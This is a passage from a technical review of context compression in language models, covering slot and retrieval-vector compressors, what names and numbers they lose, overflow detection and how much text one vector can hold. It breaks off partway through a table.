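| Llama3.1-8B with the full text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B with the full text | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

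With the full text, even the small Qwen model finished every identifier it started correctly, but with slots, the larger model finished only half of those it started correctly. Deng and colleagues explain that a long identifier spreads over several slots, so the model can find the right start and then lose its place.

The copying didn't get steadily worse as it went on, though. When the first eight digits were right, the next eight were right 68% of the time. When the first 16 were right, the remaining 16 were right 73% of the time, even though there were twice as many. A moderate chance of misreading each slot would give similar results without the model losing its place. To tell whether the model is misreading slots or losing its place, researchers could check whether the errors occur where one slot ends and the next begins.

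### Rewarding detail during training

Deng and colleagues tried two changes to training. One adds a small decoder that has to reproduce the r tokens behind each slot. With gᵢ for the keys and values of slot i, and N slots in all, the extra loss is

L_AE = −(1/N)(1/r) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | gᵢ, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where x₁ to xᵣ are the tokens that slot i replaces. Training adds a tenth of this to the ordinary next-token loss. ICAE's reader reproduces a text from all its slots together, but here every slot has to account for its own few tokens. The decoder has only one layer because a stronger one could guess much of the text, leaving the slot with less to store.

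The other change gives more weight to tokens that depend on earlier segments. The original model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from only the current segment:

dᵢ = min( log [ P(xᵢ | full text) / P(xᵢ | current segment) ], γ )

wᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ)

The weight wᵢ multiplies the loss on token i, and γ is a cap that stops a few tokens from dominating. (The published formula has the two probabilities the other way round, which would give these tokens the least weight. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the opposite.)

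Suppose a later segment of the ferry log mentions the 31 passengers again. If the model gives "31" a probability of 1/256 when it sees only the current segment and 1/2 when it sees the full text, the ratio is 128. Unless the cap applies, "31" counts 128 times as much as a token that is equally easy to predict with or without the earlier text. This weighting addresses the weak training signal that Chevalier and colleagues suspected.

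The table shows the effect on synthetic recall, where the full text scores 93.9.

| Training | 4:1 | 8:1 | 16:1 | 32:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| With the reconstruction loss | 62.0 | 34.8 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| With token weights | 54.3 | 30.2 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| With both | 62.1 | 35.2 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

At 4:1, the reconstruction loss raised recall by half without adding slots, so ordinary training had left some of the slots' capacity unused. At 32:1, neither change helped much. The slots may have been full, or a one-layer decoder may be too weak to train a slot to store 32 tokens.

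Deng and colleagues further trained a compressed model on long-document tasks and synthetic data, and its recall at 4:1 compression rose from 54.1 to 66.3.

The two changes differ more on other tasks. On learning from many examples at 16:1, token weights raised the score from 49.3 to 55.5, while the reconstruction loss lowered it to 47.1. When there are few slots, storing every token may leave less room for what the task needs. Liu and colleagues made a similar argument about copying. Both changes also reduced the boundary problem. With a 2,048-token prompt, the reconstruction loss raised the BBH score from 41.3 to 47.8 and token weights raised it to 46.3, but both results were still well below the scores away from a boundary.

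Recall still dropped sharply when Deng and colleagues tested a compressed model on texts twice as long as those used in training. The compressed model's score fell from 62.1 to 34.9, while the full-text model's fell only from 93.9 to 88.7. They describe the compressed model as continuing to perform well, which is true of the other two kinds of task they tested but not of recall.

### Taking away the nearby text

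In *UniGist*, some of the same researchers argue that training in segments is a main cause of lost detail. Within a 2,048-token segment, a token can attend to about 1,000 plain tokens on average. The model can therefore reduce its loss by relying on those plain tokens and never learn to use the slots properly.

They found that tokens in a trained model of this kind attended little to earlier segments, even in a recall task where the answer was in one of them. Much of the attention went to the start of the current segment, whether or not anything relevant was there. This shows that the model attended little to its slots, but it doesn't prove that the nearby text was the reason, since a model would also learn to ignore slots that contained little of use.

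The new design therefore removes the segments. Each token can attend to all earlier slots but only to about the last 128 tokens of plain text. It can also attend to 128 "sink" tokens added at the beginning to make training more stable. The model has to use the slots for any older text, at nearly every position instead of mainly at the start of a segment.

The table compares the design with two others at 4:1, all based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deng and colleagues modelled their spread-out design on Activation Beacon.

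| Design | Retrieval-augmented answering | Ranking passages | Summarizing | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, fine-tuned on the same data | 72.7 | 48.4 | 26.8 | 97.4 |
| AutoCompressor | 64.7 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Activation Beacon | 67.9 | 34.4 | 21.0 | 61.8 |
| UniGist | 71.3 | 45.5 | 22.9 | 91.3 |

Activation Beacon and UniGist both spread their slots through the text and store keys and values at every layer, so their slots have about the same capacity. Yet at 4:1 compression, recall rose from 61.8 with Activation Beacon to 91.3 with UniGist, so most of the details that Activation Beacon loses would probably fit in its slots. The boundary problem also disappeared with UniGist, whose perplexity was almost level across positions.

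The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing segments, because UniGist also adds the sink tokens and numbers the positions differently. A test of window size gives more direct evidence. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers varied how much plain text each token could attend to. Both recall and retrieval-augmented answering were best with a window of 128 tokens. Extra text should normally help a model, so the worse results with larger windows support the idea that too much nearby text makes it less likely to learn to use the slots. Results were also worse with smaller windows, probably because the model had too little plain text for ordinary prediction.

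*UniGist* reports all its main results at 4:1 compression, where the reconstruction loss had also helped most. These results don't show whether removing the segments would restore recall at 32:1, where neither earlier change to training made much difference.

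## Retrieval soft tokens: the topic survives better than names and numbers

The compressors described so far all learned to compress text. With retrieval soft tokens, an existing search model produces the vector, and training changes only the projector. Most of the detailed tests below use the system from *xRAG*.

### From a search vector to an input vector

The system stores about 37 million Wikipedia passages, averaging 180 tokens each. A search model called SFR, with 7 billion weights, turns each passage D into a vector E of 4,096 numbers. The projector W, with about 33 million weights, then turns E into one input vector for the reader, W(E). With a 20-token question, the reader therefore gets 21 vectors instead of about 200.

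Training has two stages. In the first, the reader receives W(E) with a prompt such as "The above text could be paraphrased as" and has to predict the passage:

L₁ = −Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | W(E), prompt, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

The target is the original passage, so this stage rewards exact wording even though the prompt asks for a paraphrase. The second stage uses about 955,000 examples of answering questions and summarizing. For a question q and answer a, the loss is

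L₂ = −Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | W(E), q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) + 2 D_KL( P(a | D, q) ‖ P(a | W(E), q) )

The last term trains the projector to make the reader answer from the vector as it would from the full passage.

With one retrieved passage per question, the vector works well in place of the full text. Mistral-7B answered 57.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passage, 65.8% with the vector and 65.9% with the full text. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the scores were 30.3%, 39.1% and 42.7%, so the vector provided 71% of the passage's benefit. On HotpotQA it provided 60%. A single keyword from the passage gave no benefit on Natural Questions, so the vector must contain more information than one keyword.

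A passage can mislead the model as well as help it, so these scores don't directly measure how much of the passage the vector holds. Of the questions Mistral-7B got right with no passage, it got 82.3% right with the vector and 74.1% with the full text. Of those it got wrong with no passage, it got 22.2% right with the vector and 29.5% with the full text. With the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the average score was 46.9 with the vector and 46.2 with the full text. The vector can't hold more of the passage than the full text does, so it must have scored higher by misleading the model less.

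Without the first training stage, Mistral-7B scored 31.3% on Natural Questions, barely better than with no passage, and did worse on HotpotQA than with no passage. Learning to reproduce passages in that stage seems to be how the projector becomes able to make most of their content available to the reader.

### What a search model has reason to keep

Search models usually learn from pairs of questions and matching passages. A common training loss is

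L = −log [ exp(q · d⁺) / Σⱼ exp(q · dⱼ) ]

where q is the question's vector, d⁺ is the matching passage's vector, and the sum runs over that passage and several others. (Real systems also scale the products.) The loss is low when the question is closer to its own passage than to the rest.

Suppose someone asks when the ferry to Inverie leaves on Tuesdays. The topic of the ferry notice is enough to separate it from passages about bread or chess. The departure time doesn't help, because it is the answer, and questions usually leave the answer out. The notice would match the question just as well if the time were 9.15 instead of 7.40, so training on this example doesn't teach the search model to record the time. Training is more likely to teach it to record details that people include in their questions, such as "Inverie".

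This is an inference from the training objective, and a search vector may still contain the time. *xRAG* cites earlier research as showing that these vectors reveal almost as much as the text.

*xRAG* compared search models by using each to turn the same passages into vectors, and the choice of model affected the scores. Averaged over four sets of questions, Mistral-7B scored 37.2 with no passage and 46.3 with the full text. It scored 44.5 with SFR's vectors, which is 80% of the gain from the full text. With vectors from DPR, an older search model with 109 million weights and 768 numbers per vector, it scored 40.5, or 36% of the gain. DPR's vectors either contain less of what the questions need or hold it in a form that is harder to translate. The search models differ in size, vector length and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

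### Whole documents in one vector

Łajewska and colleagues tested xRAG on much longer inputs than the 180-token passages it was built for. They compressed the whole context for each question into one vector, including all ten paragraphs that come with a HotpotQA question. The average length of their uncompressed prompts ranged from 840 words for TriviaQA to 6,424 words for scientific papers.

In the table, the first four scores are percentages of exactly correct answers and the last two are BERTScores multiplied by 100. Grounding is the percentage of claims that Claude 3 Haiku judged to be supported. For GSM8K, the vector replaces a set of worked examples, and the problem stays in plain text.

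| Task | Score, no context | Score, one vector | Score, full text | Grounding, one vector | Grounding, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.6 | 29.7 | 66.4 | 52 | 80 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 27.6 | 37.4 | 77.2 | 57 | 75 |
| TriviaQA | 59.0 | 69.1 | 77.3 | 73 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 42 | 50 |
| QuAC | 83.4 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 45 | 93 |
| Summarizing scientific papers | – | 80.3 | 83.4 | 39 | 97 |

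Removing HotpotQA's irrelevant paragraphs increased the vector's benefit from 5% to only 20% of the benefit of the context itself, so distracting text explains only part of the problem. Answering a HotpotQA question often requires linking details from different paragraphs, while knowing the text's main subject may be enough to answer a trivia question.

Shortening the text instead of turning it into vectors didn't work much better on HotpotQA. LLMLingua, a program that deletes less informative words, left prompts of about 390 words, and the reader model got 30.6% of the answers right. So deciding what to drop without knowing the question is hard for text as well as for vectors.

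On GSM8K, prompting with the vector gave worse results than prompting with no examples. The reader model may have failed to interpret the vector, and a vector it can't interpret can make its answers worse.

The summaries are the clearest example of fluent output that lacks the facts. Their BERTScore fell by only 4%, but the share of supported claims fell from 97% to 39%, so a summary can have the right subject and style and still be mostly invented. Grounding scores can also overstate what the vector retains, because a reader that answers a trivia question correctly from memory also makes a supported claim. Łajewska and colleagues give no grounding scores for answers written without the text, so the vector may have contributed little to the 73% on TriviaQA.

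### Places, people, dates and numbers

To see what the vectors held, Łajewska and colleagues had the reader model restate texts from them. They used 450 texts from the question sets and 450 from xRAG's pretraining data, with equal numbers of one-sentence, five-sentence and ten-sentence texts. They scored the restatements by entity matching.

With one vector per text, the reader reproduced 28% of the entities in the new texts and 25% of those in texts from the pretraining data. The table breaks this down by type. Cardinals are numbers that don't belong to another category such as dates.

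| Texts | Vectors | All | Places | Organizations | People | Cardinals | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | One per text | 28% | 39% | 32% | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| New | One per sentence | 19% | 25% | 24% | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| Pretraining | One per text | 25% | 38% | 21% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Pretraining | One per sentence | 12% | 18% | 14% | 6% | 19% | 11% |

No type reached 40%. Places did best on the new texts, and dates and cardinal numbers did worst. But in the pretraining texts, cardinal numbers survived as often as places and more than twice as often as people, so numbers are not always the most likely to be lost. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that noisy labels partly explain the low score for people, such as "Thomas Scott 1806–1816" marked as a person's name.

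Guessing may also help some entity types more than others. A reader that knows only that a text is about a valley in Montana can easily write "United States", and common numbers such as "two" can appear in almost any long passage, but the date of a wedding would be hard to guess. The experiment did not have the reader write about the same topic without the vector, so it doesn't show how many of these entities the reader could produce anyway. The percentages also depend on the prompts.

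One example text says that the hotel chain Motel 6 has advertised on the radio since 1986 with the voice of the writer Tom Bodett, and gives the slogan "We'll leave the light on for you". The reader reproduced the chain's name and the slogan, but it left out Bodett and the radio and dated the advertising to 1962, the year the chain was founded. The slogan is famous, so the reader may have needed only the chain's name to produce it. Another text was a school mathematics problem about how many gigs a band had played if its four members earned $20 each per gig and $400 in total. The reader's restatement was "25 × 40 = 10", which kept the topic of arithmetic but lost the band and all the original numbers.

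Łajewska and colleagues read restatements of ten texts under 20 prompts and concluded that an xRAG vector mainly captures the general topic, and sometimes the main person or thing the text is about. They attribute this to the search model, which learned to judge whether documents are similar. Their next experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete.

### Retraining the projector

Using one vector per sentence instead of one per document made most results worse with the original projector, as the table above shows for entities. On TriviaQA, the share of correct answers fell from 69.1% to 22.4%, far below the score with no document. QuAC was an exception, with a slightly higher score in a reproduction of xRAG. In pretraining, the projector had always turned a whole text, usually several sentences long, into one vector. Tuning used several vectors for longer contexts, but each represented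 a chunk of about 180 tokens, so training still included few vectors for single sentences.

Łajewska and colleagues therefore retrained the projector in several ways. In the "sentence" version, they pretrained it to reproduce single sentences, then tuned it on questions with one vector for each sentence of the context. The "two-step" version added a second round of pretraining between these stages, in which the reader had to reproduce longer texts from several sentence vectors.

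The table compares these with their own reproduction of xRAG, using one vector per sentence throughout.

| Measure | Reproduced xRAG | Sentence | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities reproduced | 13% | 20% | 50% |
| Correct answers, HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 17.4% | 42.3% | 46.2% |
| Correct answers, HotpotQA | 1.4% | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 36.1% | 52.1% |
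| Grounding, HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 47 | 52 | 58 |
| Grounding, HotpotQA | 31 | 34 | 23 |
| Grounding, TriviaQA | 71 | 65 | 55 |
| Grounding, QuAC | 47 | 42 | 39 |
| Grounding, summaries | 26 | 46 | 30 |

The rise from 13% to 50% overstates the gain from retraining, because the 13% came from a projector that couldn't handle sentence vectors. The 28% for one vector per text came from the published version of xRAG and isn't the baseline for this comparison.

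The share of cardinal numbers recovered rose from 9% to 50% with one vector per sentence, and from 23% to 36% with one vector per text. The second increase must have come from training the projector, because the search model's vectors were the same and the reader still received only one. One-sentence texts also allow a fair comparison, since they get a single vector under either arrangement. Their word overlap, measured by ROUGE-1, rose from 0.19 to 0.40.

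The examples suggest the same thing. Given a text about a place with a population of 1,871, the reader wrote "1,871" with one retrained projector and "1,870" with the other. It could hardly have guessed either figure, so the search vector must have recorded the population quite precisely, although matching passages with questions seldom requires such precision. The reader could still get names wrong. With the same two projectors, it gave the correct year for an album, 2003, but changed the title *Mary Star of the Sea* to "The Sea Mary" and "The Mary Star".

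The experiment doesn't fully show which change to the training helped, because the two-step version added both an extra round of pretraining and practice in reproducing text from several vectors.

Extra vectors helped the reader restate text once it could use them. On new ten-sentence texts, the two-step projector scored 0.20 on ROUGE-1 with one vector and 0.32 with ten. But the reader could restate sentences without being able to find the right one to answer a question. On the full HotpotQA contexts, the two-step version answered 14.5% of questions correctly with one vector per sentence and 27.7% with a single vector for the whole context. On TriviaQA, it scored 52.1%, still below the 59.0% that the reader scored from memory.

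Grounding didn't improve in step with entity retention either. With one vector per sentence, the two-step version's grounding fell on three of the five tasks and rose on two. With one vector per context, it fell on all five, while the sentence version's rose on all five. Pretraining that helps a reader reproduce details may make its answers less faithful to them.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the retrained versions because the grounding scores exclude empty responses. With sentence vectors, the reproduced xRAG gave 56 empty responses on HotpotQA and 54 on TriviaQA, apparently out of 100 each, while the two-step version gave two and zero, respectively. The reproduced model may have returned an empty response in many of the cases where it would otherwise have produced unsupported content.

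### Predicting when the vector will fail

Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict which questions a reader would get wrong because of an xRAG vector. They define overflow for question i as

Oᵢ = 1 if the reader is right with the full text and wrong with the vector, and 0 otherwise

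The test included only questions that the reader answered correctly with the full text. A working detector could let the system send the reader the passage's text without first running it on an inadequate vector.

One idea was that an overloaded vector might look like noise. Belikova and colleagues measured this with three statistics, one of which is Hoyer's sparsity:

H(v) = (√d − ‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

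where d is the number of entries in v, ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖v‖₂ is the vector's length. H is 0 when all the entries are equally large and 1 when only one isn't zero. The other statistics measure how evenly the vector's energy spreads over frequencies and how heavy the tails of its values are.

They also trained simple classifiers on the vectors themselves. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5.

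| What the detector uses | TriviaQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, predictability and redundancy of the text | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Statistics of the passage vector | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The passage vector | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| The passage and question vectors | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The reader's attention while answering | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The statistics distinguished xRAG vectors from ordinary token vectors almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.95, but were nearly useless for predicting failure. Adding the question's vector to the passage's raised the average AUC for predicting failure to about 0.72. That is much better than chance, but a predictor with that AUC would still misrank more than a quarter of pairs made up of one failure and one success.

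It makes sense that failure should depend on the question. A slot Z is good enough for a question q about a document D if the reader gives nearly the same answers either way:

P(a | Z, q) ≈ P(a | D, q)

A vector for the ferry notice that holds only the topic and the destination is enough to answer "Where does the ferry go?" but not "How many passengers does it carry?" Whether the vector is adequate therefore depends on the question and can't be judged from the vector alone.

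Belikova and colleagues conclude that detecting overflow requires modelling how the question and the passage interact. Their results are weaker support for this than they seem. A linear classifier did about as well as more complex ones, and when it receives the two vectors side by side, its score is

score = u · x + v · q + c

for passage vector x, question vector q and trained weights u, v and c. It adds one number for the passage to another for the question and can't check whether this passage's vector holds what this question asks for. The improvement could come simply from recognizing hard questions. If a reader already knows the answer to a popular trivia question, for example, a poor vector won't make much difference. A detector that saw only the question would show how much of the 0.72 comes from this, but the comparison doesn't include one. Ranking several questions about the same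 passage would be a better test still.

The definition of "overflow" is also broader than the name suggests, because it covers any wrong answer that the full text would have prevented, whether or not the vector ran out of room. In some of these failures, the vector may contain the detail but the projector didn't pass it on. The classifiers did almost as well on the search model's vectors before projection, with an average AUC of 0.70 using both question and passage. The failures are therefore partly predictable at that stage, but this result doesn't show what causes them.

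### Several vectors, chosen for the question

The results by entity type and the overflow results all come from xRAG with a frozen 7-billion-parameter Mistral reader. They don't show that retrieval soft tokens in general lose dates or keep places. Other systems train the compressor itself and give each passage more than one vector, and they have mostly been tested on question answering.

PISCO, one such system, compresses each passage without seeing the question and learns from answers that a teacher model wrote. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares PISCO with xRAG and with the paper's own system, SeleCom, whose compressor does see the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model marked correct when each system had one retrieved passage.

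| System, with a Mistral-7B reader | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage, original reader | 38.2 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| xRAG | 40.8 | 36.7 | 45.7 |
| PISCO | 39.9 | 38.4 | 54.2 |
| Full text, original reader | 41.0 | 38.9 | 58.6 |
| SeleCom | 50.9 | 37.7 | 57.5 |
| Full text, tuned reader | 50.9 | 35.8 | 56.0 |

PopQA asks about people and things that are often obscure, so readers can answer fewer of its questions without the passage. PISCO and xRAG did similarly there, but PISCO did much better on HotpotQA, where the reader needs more of the passage. This may be because PISCO uses several vectors or because its compressor is trained. Exact matching would have hidden these results. PISCO scored below 1% on all three datasets by that measure, presumably because its answers are wordier than the reference answers.

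Liu, Jia and colleagues argue that compressing a whole passage is both unnecessary and harmful. They trained a compressor to reproduce documents through a frozen reader, then gave the reader a compressed biographical note about Olaf Hustvedt, an American naval officer. The reader reproduced the text when asked for it, but also when told to ignore it and write a particular string of random letters. When given the uncompressed note, the same reader wrote the letters. With the compressed note, almost all of the reader's attention went to the compressed vectors and hardly any to the instruction.

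Their mathematical explanation is that training for full compression pushes the vectors towards directions and lengths that attract too much attention, and they conclude that full compression conflicts with following instructions. A narrower possible explanation is that the compressor learned only to make a frozen reader recite, and vectors that act as a command to recite do this very well. ICAE has a second training stage partly to prevent this, in which its slots have to support many different prompts. Liu, Jia and colleagues show the test for only one document, but they report that a reader trained to answer questions from such vectors also sometimes ignored the question.

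SeleCom avoids the problem by compressing only the information needed to answer the question. Its compressor, a model with 0.6 billion weights, takes as input the question and the passage, followed by eight added tokens. A projector turns the eight tokens' output vectors into two input vectors for the reader. Liu, Jia and colleagues trained the compressor on about 14 million synthetic questions about Wikipedia passages, without any reconstruction task, and then tuned the reader.

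SeleCom matched the full text when the full-text reader had the same tuning. It scored ten points higher than xRAG on Natural Questions, but that comparison is less informative because tuning the reader also raised the full-text score by ten points.

The compressor that makes such a slot is given the question and trained using the answer, so it can work out the answer itself and store only that. For "How many passengers does the ferry carry?", a slot holding only "31" would be enough, even if it kept nothing else about the ferry. A high score then shows that the compressor can work out answers from the passage, and perhaps that it could already answer some questions without it, but is weak evidence of how much of the text two vectors can hold. The slot may also be useless for a follow-up question, so the compressor has to process the passage again for each one. Even so, on Natural Questions,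 SeleCom took 49 milliseconds to produce the first word of an answer, compared with 69 with the full text.

### Giving relevant passages more room

A search program often returns many passages, most of which don't contain the answer. Sakhno, Davydenko and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMem*, divide a fixed number of vectors among 25 passages according to how relevant each one seems. Their compressor reads the question with each passage and produces a relevance score as well as a series of candidate vectors. The share for passage i is

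aᵢ = B · exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where B is the total number of vectors, sᵢ is the standardized relevance score and τ controls how unequal the shares are. The software rounds the shares to whole numbers and keeps that many vectors from the start of each series.

If three passages with scores of 1.32, −0.22 and −1.10 share 27 vectors, an equal split gives them nine each. With τ = 1 they get 21, four and two. With τ = 0.5 they get 26, one and none, so the last passage is left out.

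The table shows the percentage of responses that contained a correct answer. Sakhno and colleagues retrained PISCO and OSCAR on the same data as AdaMem. OSCAR also reads the question with each passage but gives every passage the same number of vectors.

| System | TriviaQA, 16:1 | TriviaQA, 64:1 | PopQA, 16:1 | PopQA, 64:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCO | 79.8 | – | 53.6 | – |
| OSCAR | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.4 | 49.8 |
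| AdaMem | 84.0 | 83.3 | 61.6 | 59.6 |

With no passages, the scores were 71.9 on TriviaQA and 26.5 on PopQA. With the full text of all 25 passages, they were 84.4 and 60.2. So even PISCO, which doesn't see the question, provided about 80% of the full passages' benefit on PopQA. In the same test, xRAG scored 26.9 on TriviaQA and 11.2 on PopQA, far below the scores with no passages. These low scores reflect the use of xRAG with many passages more than what one of its vectors holds, since Łajewska and colleagues had already found that its reader can't use several vectors in sequence.

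Giving the compressor the question improved scores by a few points at 16:1, judging by the difference between PISCO and OSCAR. Dividing the vectors unequally added a little more at 16:1 and much more at 64:1, where AdaMem beat OSCAR by almost ten points on PopQA. On HotpotQA at 64:1, AdaMem scored 44.2 and OSCAR 36.3, compared with 32.3 with no passages and 51.5 with the full text.

The 64:1 ratio is an average over all 25 passages, and AdaMem compresses the most relevant ones much less. It gave the top passages a median of about ten vectors each. The compressor takes at most 128 tokens per passage, so this is only about 13:1. Most of the saving comes from nearly discarding the other passages. AdaMem's results at 64:1 therefore don't show that a passage keeps its details when the compressor packs 64 tokens into each vector.

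AdaMem's advantage may also come partly from training its reader on passages with different numbers of vectors. OSCAR's reader was trained only with the full number, then tested with fewer. Training OSCAR with varying numbers of vectors would separate this effect from the benefit of giving relevant passages more vectors.

Sakhno and colleagues prove that their rule gives the best possible division if the value of a passage grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors it gets. The total value to maximize is then

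Σᵢ wᵢ ln mᵢ, with Σᵢ mᵢ = B

where mᵢ is the number of vectors for passage i and wᵢ is its usefulness. At the best division, one more vector must be worth the same to every passage, so wᵢ/mᵢ is equal for all of them and mᵢ is proportional to wᵢ. Setting wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) gives the rule above.

The logarithm assumes that the first few vectors are the most useful and later ones only refine them. That is plausible for a passage's topic, which one vector can convey, but less so for a long identifier, whose first half is almost useless without the second. Sakhno and colleagues don't report separate results for names, dates or numbers, so it isn't clear how well the rule works when the answer is one of these.

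## Is there room for the lost detail?

In several of the systems described so far, better training recovered names and numbers from slots of the same size, so those slots had not been full. These results don't show the most a slot could hold. A vector's capacity is a separate limit from how much a compressor learns to store in it and how much a reader can use.

On paper, ICAE has far more space than it needs. With 16 bits for each number, its 128 slots of 4,096 numbers hold

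128 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 8.4 million bits

A text of 512 tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 needs no more than

512 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 7,700 bits

even if every token is a complete surprise. By this count, the slots could hold the text more than a thousand times over.

The count overstates how much a slot can store. In a file on a disk, every pattern of bits can stand for something different, but a slot can store only differences that change what the reader does. If flipping the last bit of a number never affects the reader's output, that bit stores nothing. Many patterns also represent extremely large or small numbers, unlike any the reader received in training. Very different vectors can also make a reader produce the same text, so many patterns store the same message. Only experiments with a real reader can show how much of the space is usable.

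### How much fits in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues ran such experiments without a compressor. They put one vector of random numbers in front of a text, froze the model and adjusted the vector to raise the probability of each correct token. Each text needed its own vector and its own search of up to 5,000 steps, which took as long as 20 minutes for a long text and a large model.

A single vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to predict up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy under teacher forcing. That is three times as much text as ICAE compresses into 128 slots. The table compares results on old books and random word sequences. The last column divides the information gain on random words by the vector's nominal size in bits.

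| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book text (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain, books (bits) | Gain, random (bits) | Share of nominal bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 6.9% |

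For Llama-3.1-8B, the longest book text was twice as long as the longest random one, but the information gain was nearly the same. The vector seems to have a fixed budget of bits, and a text uses it up at a rate that depends on how hard the text is to predict. Kuratov and colleagues found that if H is the model's total loss on a text without the vector and C is the model's budget, then roughly

loss with the vector ≈ max(0, H − C)

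A text with a total loss below C bits can be reconstructed exactly from the vector. If the loss is higher, the vector removes about C bits of it and leaves the rest. With a capacity of 4,900 bits, a vector could hold up to about 1,630 tokens of a text with a loss of 3 bits per token, but only 700 tokens at 7 bits per token. So a page of names and departure times would fill a vector much sooner than a page of a novel.

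The budget varies somewhat with the type of text. The research model Pythia-1.4B gained 40% more bits on random words than on books. Still, information gain predicts the limit much better than length does.

Kuratov and colleagues also argue that larger models use the space in a vector better, but they base this on listing the 3-billion and 8-billion Llama models as having vectors of the same length, which appears to be a mistake. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) gives the 3-billion model's vectors as 3,072 numbers long. With that figure, all three Llama models use 6.9% of their nominal bits on random words. Pythia-1.4B uses half as much with vectors as long as those of Llama-3.2-1B, so something other than length matters too.

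ICAE's 128 slots supplied an estimated 4,300 bits about a random text, while here a single vector of the same length as one slot supplied about 4,500. The readers were different models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference per vector. ICAE's compressor probably used only a small part of the space it had.

Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that *The Hobbit*, at about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't test this, and the smaller model's capacity was already below proportional growth at 16 vectors.

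Compressing text into a vector reduces the number of positions the model has to process, but it doesn't save disk space. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, slightly more than the plain text it reproduces, while an ordinary program such as zlib shrinks the same books by more than half.

### Can a compressor learn to find these vectors?

A compressor reads a text once and must produce its slots immediately, using what it learned from other texts, while the search can check its vector against the text thousands of times. The search therefore proves only that a good vector exists, not that a compressor could learn to produce one.

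Sastre and Rosá independently repeated the search on 60 English and Spanish passages, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced each one from its own single vector. The two sets of longer passages averaged 213 and 237 tokens. The researchers compare this result with 500xCompressor, which scores only about 0.6 on ROUGE-1 when it compresses texts of similar length into one slot, even though that slot stores far more numbers.

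A search can fail even when there is room for the text. In the same study, Sastre and Rosá got Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce only one of 20 passages averaging 213 tokens, whereas Kuratov and colleagues had managed 512 tokens with that model. Sastre and Rosá used different learning rates and stopped each search after 3,000 steps, a limit that searches with this small model nearly always reached. Such searches therefore give only a lower bound on capacity.

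Whether a compressor could learn to produce such vectors depends partly on how the vectors are arranged. Kuratov and colleagues found several vectors for the same text by starting from different random numbers. Many were no more alike than vectors for different texts, and blending gradually from one to another produced errors at some point between them. That would make it hard for a compressor to learn a rule that turns texts into vectors.

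Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, are more hopeful. They gave a frozen model one vector followed by enough copies of a second to match the text's length, and had it produce the whole text in one pass, without feeding any words back in. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of ordinary text this way. When the input was only copies of a single vector, the one model they tried couldn't reliably produce even two tokens. They also looked for curved paths between different solutions for the same text and report that the solutions form connected regions. This suggests that a compressor could learn to find them, but they didn't train one.

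Tarasov and colleagues tested something closer to a shared code. They wrote each vector as

e = Wz + b

where z is a list of 256 numbers for one text, and W and b are the same for all texts. On 50 texts, with W and b trained together with the lists, the small model SmolLM2-1.7B could reproduce 742 tokens per text on average. With W and b fixed and only z adjusted for 50 new texts, it managed fewer than nine. The shared part has over half a million numbers and may have stored some of the original texts itself. This failure counts against one simple kind of code, and a compressor with billions of weights might still learn a more complicated one.

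### Adding tokens until copying fails

Tarasov and colleagues also changed the test of success. Their method, progressive cramming, starts by searching for a vector that makes the model produce the first token. They then add the second token to the target and continue the search from that vector. They keep adding tokens one at a time until the search can no longer get every token right within its step limit.

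With Llama-3.1-8B, this reached an average of 1,438 tokens on 50 book extracts. The table compares it with three sets of runs with the earlier method, in which the target is 1,568 tokens from the start.

| Method | Right under teacher forcing | Wrong tokens per text | Right in free generation |
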